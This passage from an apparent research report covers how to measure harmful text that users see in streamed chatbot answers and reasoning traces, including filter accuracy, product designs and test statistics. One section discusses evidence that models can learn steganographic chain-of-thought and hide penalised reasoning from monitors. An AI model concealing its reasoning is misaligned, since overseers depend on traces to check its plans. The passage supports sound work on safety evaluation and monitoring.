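| OpenAI Moderation API | 21.3 / 3.5 | 43.6 / 37.1 | 57.9 / 52.3 |

All six filters did worse on traces from all three models, though the drop ranged from almost nothing to 35 points. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the traces' length and safe conclusions, which can make a filter miss harmful steps in the middle.

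They also trained their own filter on 7,000 labelled traces. Its three-billion-parameter version reached an F1 score of 91.8 on their test set, about 36 points above LlamaGuard-4. Some of the test traces came from models whose traces were not in the training data, but the training and test labels used the same definitions of harm, which would favour this filter over those built for other policies.

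Wu and colleagues later tested 18 filters and found a smaller gap, with an average F1 score of 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on traces. Qwen3Guard's largest version scored 83.6 on answers and 75.7 on traces, which is consistent with its developers' own timing test, where detection was slower on reasoning text. The best filter, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe ones. When users had encoded their requests, for example with a simple cipher, the filter's F1 score on traces fell from 84.3 to 38.9.

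Both groups tested the filters on finished traces, so these scores don't measure how much of a harmful trace a user would see before the filter acted. A filter that reads a trace as the model writes it would reach the harmful part before any reassuring conclusion.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether filters could locate the harm. They recorded the passages that supported each label, then checked whether filters that explain their verdicts pointed to the same words. The best filter's overlap score on traces was 14.9%. An explanation that paraphrased those passages would also score badly, so the score may understate how much harm the filters recognised.

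Images can make harm in a trace harder to recognise. In *GuardTrace-VL*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a request with a picture of a locked electrical distribution box. The trace included instructions for getting past the lock, while the answer recommended calling a professional. A filter that checked only the answer would find sensible advice, and one that checked the trace without the picture might not identify the kind of box.

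Xiang and colleagues trained a filter that reads the image, question, trace and answer together. It reached an F1 score of 93.1% on their test, a 13.5% improvement on the strongest earlier method. But each example has a single label for the question, trace and answer, and an "unsafe" label doesn't indicate whether the harm was in the trace, the answer or both. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the filter catches harmful traces that end in safe answers.

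The next table compares how the four groups built their datasets. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between people who label the same items. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance.

| Dataset | Models that wrote the text | Sample | Who labelled it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE (Wu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and an edited version of each | 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and answer | Three models by majority vote, with people handling cases that lacked a verifiable quotation | No figure in the main text |
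| HarmThoughts (Kakkar and colleagues) | OpenThinker-7B, DeepSeek-R1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and QwQ-32B | 1,018 traces | Eight people for 691 sentences, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the full set | Kappa of 0.74 and 0.80 in two groups |
| ReasoningShield, filter comparison (Li, Wang and colleagues) | Doubao-Seed-1.6, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 800 answers and 800 traces | Three experts by majority vote | Kappa of 0.72 |
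| ReasoningShield, test set (Li, Wang and colleagues) | The same four and four open models | 2,200 traces | Three researchers by majority vote | Kappa of 0.75 |
| GuardTrace-VL (Xiang and colleagues) | Three open models for training, with three commercial models added for testing | 9,862 training and 2,000 test examples | Three models by vote, with experts settling split votes and checking every test example | No figure in the main text |

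The ReasoningShield test set leaves out traces on which no two researchers agreed. That probably removed some of the hardest cases, as with the Qwen3Guard timing data.

### One trace in three products

Li, Hou and colleagues describe one trace in which GLM-Z1-9B responded to a request for a way to poison someone's food. The model considered types of poison, doses, how to mask the taste and how to avoid detection. It then refused and suggested contacting emergency services if someone was in danger.

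Suppose this trace had 600 tokens, of which 300 in the middle were harmful. The table shows what a user would receive from each of three products built on the same model.

| What the product does with the trace | What the user receives | Harmful tokens released | Final-answer evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows it raw | The whole trace, then the refusal | 300 | Safe |
| Shows a summary | A sentence or two about the reasoning, then the refusal | None, unless the summary repeats harmful detail | Safe |
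| Keeps it on the provider's servers | The refusal | 0 | Safe |

In the first product, the harmful part would take 12 seconds to appear at 25 tokens a second. Collapsing the trace behind a button would make a user less likely to read it, but would not reduce the exposure if the text had already reached the device.

Whether the second product shows users harmful content depends on its summary. "The model considered the request and decided to refuse" is harmless, but a summary that named a poison and a dose might pass on the most dangerous part of the trace in only 15 harmful tokens. A tester therefore has to score the summary itself, as OpenAI did for o1, and can't infer its safety from the trace or the answer.

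The third product creates no exposure as long as the trace stays with the provider. But a company that builds on the provider's model may receive the trace through the developer interface and store it in its own logs. The provider then no longer controls the text, and anyone with access to those logs can read it.

Some systems also keep earlier reasoning in the conversation history. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by deleting the protected record from the model's instructions after the first reply, leaving it only in the earlier trace, and then having the user ask what the model had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations (14%). Text that a product hid in one turn could therefore reach the user in the next.

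Li, Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all providers showed users full reasoning traces. Their claim covered models such as Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, and a tester needs to check what a product displays now.

### Whether scoring traces would teach models to conceal their reasoning

Developers and safety researchers read traces to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't, such as cheating on a task. If testers publish scores for harmful traces, a developer may train the model to leave harmful content out of its traces. The model could then still form the same plans without the traces showing them.

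*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, 2025) provides direct evidence that a model can learn to disguise its reasoning. When training penalised particular strings that the model needed to use in its traces, the model substituted other strings and went on solving the task in the same way. When the penalised strings belonged to a wider class, the model also learned to encode members of that class that it had not met in training. The experiment does not show how often ordinary safety training has this effect.

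OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company put no direct training pressure on either model's reasoning traces, because it had earlier found that models could learn to hide their thinking when training directly penalised "bad thoughts". OpenAI also told developers to filter, moderate or summarise the traces before showing them to users.

The two decisions are compatible because they apply to different versions of the trace. The model writes freely, a monitor reads the raw trace, and the user sees a filtered version or none. Measuring exposure in the user's version does not change how the model writes its trace, as long as the developer keeps the scores out of training.

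That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a developer who never uses the score as a reward might still choose the trained version with the cleanest traces. Repeated often enough, that choice would favour models that conceal their reasoning as well as models that reason more safely. The developer can avoid this by improving the display filter when exposure is high and leaving the model unchanged.

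Changing a model's reasoning without retraining it can also make the trace less informative. Li, Hou and colleagues tried steering, which adjusts a model's activations as it runs. On a separate set of about 2,000 prompts, steering cut the number of severe traces from MiMo-7B-RL-Zero from 237 to 54, but the number of severe answers only from 212 to 161. So at least 107 of the remaining severe answers followed a trace that the judges did not rate as severe. The totals before steering do not imply any such cases. After steering, someone watching the traces for severe content would have missed most of the severe answers, though the model need not have concealed anything.

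A filter on the displayed copy avoids this problem, and its mistakes affect users less than an answer filter's. If it wrongly hides a harmless trace, the user still gets the answer. An operator could therefore accept a false-alarm rate like YuFeng-XGuard-8B's 15.8% for traces, even though wrongly blocking that share of answers would make most products unusable.

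## How to run a test that measures exposure

A tester can measure exposure with the same prompts and judges as an ordinary safety test. The tester also needs to record when each piece of output reached the recipient and run enough prompts to estimate how often harmful text got through.

Official guidance covers some of this work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on defining what they measure, keeping logs and reporting uncertainty, but does not cover tests of safeguards. The Network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the European Union. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduces a draft guide to benchmarks and says guidelines for other kinds of test will follow. A later NIST draft,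 *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for designing customised tests, which could include one for exposure.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan for testing protections against misuse. An exposure test could supply part of the evidence for such a plan.

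### Define the recipient, the harm and the product

The tester first decides whose exposure to measure. For an ordinary user, the relevant text is what the page displayed. For someone trying to extract dangerous information, it is everything that reached the browser. For a company that builds on the model, it includes any reasoning traces that reach its logs. The choice can change the result completely, as it would for the answers that Baidu-Chat sent but did not fully display.

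The tester then writes down the harm policy. The International Network recommends a precise, operational definition of whatever the test measures. One example is "the number of tokens, in sentences that break the self-harm policy, that reach the browser before the stream stops". The policy also needs to state how severe a violation must be to count, because some filters let milder violations through by design.

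Next, the tester fixes and records the product's settings: the model version, the provider, the release mode, the chunk size, how often the filter runs, its thresholds, and whether web search and displayed reasoning are on. These should match what customers use. If the tester adjusts anything during testing, such as the judge's instructions or the length of a buffer, the final results should come from prompts not used to make the adjustment.

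Making such adjustments with a small set of examples is risky. Cao and colleagues used 112 harmless clips to set one threshold that only 1% of harmless clips were supposed to cross, but 3.5% of new clips crossed it.

### Record everything that arrives

The test should record every message the recipient's device receives, with its arrival time and type (answer text, reasoning, search results, or an instruction to remove something). The recording software must save each message immediately, since the product may delete it seconds later. A screen recording shows when the text became visible and for how long.

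An outside tester may not know how a model divides text into tokens, but can count characters instead. Dividing the character count by four gives a rough token count for English.

The International Network advises starting with a small run to catch errors. For this test, that run should include a few prompts known to trigger the filter. If the recording of a retracted answer contains only the refusal, the equipment is failing to capture the text shown before the retraction.

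### Judge the final answer, the released text and the reasoning separately

For each prompt, the judge separately scores the final answer, all the answer text the recipient received, and any reasoning or summary the product displayed, because a single score would hide which part caused the harm. The judge should read the released text without the refusal that replaced it, so that the refusal doesn't influence the verdict.

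If the released text is harmful, the tester finds where the harm begins by giving the judge the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, as Ant Group did for its benchmark. A 30-sentence answer could need 30 judgements. A binary search would need about five, but it works only if the judge never changes its verdict back to "safe" as the text grows. The judge then labels each sentence after the first harmful one, because some may be harmless.

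People need to check a sample of these labels, including labels for answers that the filter cut off mid-sentence, because automatic judges can mislabel unusual-looking text or video. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the frames of video clips, their automatic judge labeled 54% of the shuffled clips harmful, while people labeled only 11% that way. When the frames were in their normal order, people agreed with 87% of the judge's "harmful" labels.

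The sample size limits the precision of the measured agreement rate. If people agree with 190 of 200 labels, the rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%.

### Add harmless prompts and a run without the filter

To measure false interruptions, the tester also runs harmless prompts, some ordinary and some that look dangerous, and counts how many answers the filter stops.

Some of these apparent mistakes may come from the test rather than the product. Ant Group warns in the *SingProbe Technical Report* that its sets of ordinary questions may contain a few unsafe items. Judges also make mistakes. In the video experiment, a filter that followed the judge's labels exactly would have interrupted 3.1% of the harmless streams. The tester should read the flagged answers before counting them as the product's mistakes.

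Testers can separate the model's effect on exposure from the filter's by running the harmful prompts again with the filter off. Suppose two products each show harmful text in 4% of answers. In the first, the model writes harmful text in 40% of answers, and the filter prevents exposure in 90% of those cases. In the second, the model writes harmful text in only 5% of answers, but the filter prevents exposure in just 20% of those cases. The first company should work on its model and the second on its filter.

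Outsiders usually can't switch a product's filter off, so they need the provider's help for this step. If the product also filters prompts, testers can switch off each filter in turn to see which one blocked the content.

### How many prompts to run

Suppose a tester runs 300 different prompts once each, and none causes exposure. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A higher rate would make it even less likely. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is therefore about 1%. For $n$ clean, independent trials, the bound is

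$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An upper bound of 0.1% on the exposure rate requires about 3,000 trials with no exposures. A low bound matters for a large service because a 1% exposure rate on 10,000 similar requests a day would mean 100 exposures a day.

The calculation assumes that the judge catches every exposure. If it overlooks one in six, the bound rises from 1% to 1.2%.

It also assumes the prompts are a random sample of the requests the tester cares about. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Finding no exposures on 300 English prompts about poisons does not bound the exposure rate for prompts about self-harm, or for the same prompts in Chinese.

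### Why repeats are necessary but not independent

The result of a prompt can vary from run to run, as it did in the recorded Chinese chat services. If a prompt causes exposure in 30% of runs, a single run will miss it 70% of the time, and five runs will all miss it about 17% of the time ($0.7^5$).

| How often the prompt causes exposure | Missed by 1 run | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
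| 10% of runs | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 30% of runs | 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% of runs | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

Running 60 prompts five times each gives weaker evidence than running 300 different prompts once each, though both produce 300 answers. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so a fifth run adds less information than a new prompt would. A tester who ran one harmless cooking question 300 times would learn nothing about other requests.

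Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. As *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, gives it, the formula is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1),$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of runs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. If $\rho$ is 0.5, five runs give a design effect of 3, so 300 answers are worth about 100 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean result is then roughly 3%, not 1%. If every run of a prompt always gave the same result, the 300 answers would be worth only 60, and the bound would be 4.9%. A tester who sees no exposure at all can't estimate $\rho$ from the results, so the cautious choice is to count prompts, not answers.

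Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the runs of each question, then calculating the uncertainty across questions. Translations and rewordings of one prompt also belong in one group for this calculation. On a mathematics test that asks the same questions in several languages, Miller found that grouping related questions nearly doubled the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping tripled the standard error. The correction becomes unreliable with few groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does these calculations.

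When estimating an overall rate on a fixed budget, it is usually better to add new prompts than to repeat the same ones. In Miller's example, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, while asking twice as many questions cuts it by half. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds in that example. Repeats are more useful for finding prompts that fail only occasionally.

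An exposure test should use the product's normal temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's wording is. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can even make the scores vary more between questions.

### An invented set of results

Suppose a tester compares two versions of one chatbot. The tester uses 500 prompts that seek harmful answers, running each five times, and 1,000 harmless prompts, running each once. To give both versions the same text, the tester records the model's full answers and notes where the filter would have raised an alarm. The filter checks each answer every 50 tokens, and the model writes 25 tokens a second.

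The parallel version releases text immediately, while the buffered version holds back each 50-token chunk until the filter has passed it. Both replace a flagged answer with a refusal. All the figures in the table are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Parallel version | Buffered version |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer violation rate, all 2,500 answers | 1.6% | 1.6% |
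| Prompts with exposure in at least one of five runs | 33% (29–37%) | 14% (11–17%) |
| Harmful tokens shown, median | 31 | 0 |
| Harmful tokens shown, 95th percentile | 220 | 220 |
| Harmful tokens shown, total | 24,700 | 12,300 |
| Harmless answers interrupted | 3% (2–4%) | 3% (2–4%) |
| Added wait for first text | None | 2 seconds |

The median and 95th percentile cover the 500 answers in which the model wrote something harmful. The filter never flagged 40 of these, so both versions have a final-answer violation rate of 1.6% (40 of 2,500). Judged by final answers alone, the filter stopped 92% of the harmful answers. But the parallel version prevented all exposure in only 60 of the 500 (12%), and the buffered version did so in 370 (74%).

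The 95th percentile is the same in both columns because both versions released the 40 missed answers in full. Those answers account for 9,600 harmful tokens, or 78% of the buffered version's total. The company could reduce those tokens by improving the filter's accuracy, but not by holding chunks back.

The share of prompts with exposure depends on the number of runs per prompt, so a tester must report both. A prompt that causes exposure in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in five runs, and therefore of being counted. Also publishing the share of individual answers with exposure (17.6% and 5.2% here) makes it easier to compare tests with different numbers of runs.

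The repeats also widen the uncertainty. If all 2,500 answers were independent, the interval for the final-answer violation rate would be 1.1% to 2.1%. With a design effect of 3, it is 0.7% to 2.5%.

Using the same recordings for both versions narrows the interval around the difference between them. The share of prompts with exposure differs by 19 percentage points. With separate sets of prompts, the interval would run from 14 to 24 points. Because every prompt that caused exposure in the buffered version also did so in the parallel one, comparing the versions prompt by prompt gives an interval of 16 to 22 points.

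For percentiles and totals, the tester can use the bootstrap, as Cao and colleagues did for video. A computer draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's five runs together, and recalculates the percentile or total. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

Replaying recordings leaves out network delays and slow stop signals, so the tester should also run some prompts through both live versions.

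### Products that hold back every answer

This work is unnecessary for a product that holds back everything it sends until the filter has checked the whole answer, because users receive only the final answer. In the invented test, full buffering would leave only the 40 missed answers, which a final-answer evaluation already counts.

The tester still has to confirm that the product works this way. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes an add-on that passes text to Amazon's filter and lets the operator choose how many tokens to buffer. By default, the add-on checks only what users send, and the operator has to change a setting to check what the model writes. A company could install it, set a buffer size and wrongly assume that the filter was checking the model's answers.

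A product can also stop buffering after its safety test. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the programming toolkit AI SDK, is meant for developers who find Azure's default streaming slow. It includes a solution reported by users, which is to switch the content filter to asynchronous mode. Text then arrives sooner because it is released before the check. Someone trying to fix a speed problem could therefore expose users to unchecked text without changing the model or the filter's thresholds.

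Holding back the answer also does nothing about search links, displayed reasoning, or answers that the service releases unchecked when its filter is down.

A fully buffered product therefore needs a smaller test than the full procedure. The tester can send a few dozen prompts that trigger the filter, confirm that no answer text, links or reasoning reach the device before the check finishes, and repeat this whenever the settings change. This test would probably reveal a wrong setting but could easily miss a rare outage, so the operator also needs to monitor whether the filter ran on each live request.

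A product that holds back one chunk at a time needs the full test. In the video experiment, the video model checked every chunk before release, but viewers would still have seen harmful frames in 10.4% of streams from harmful requests.
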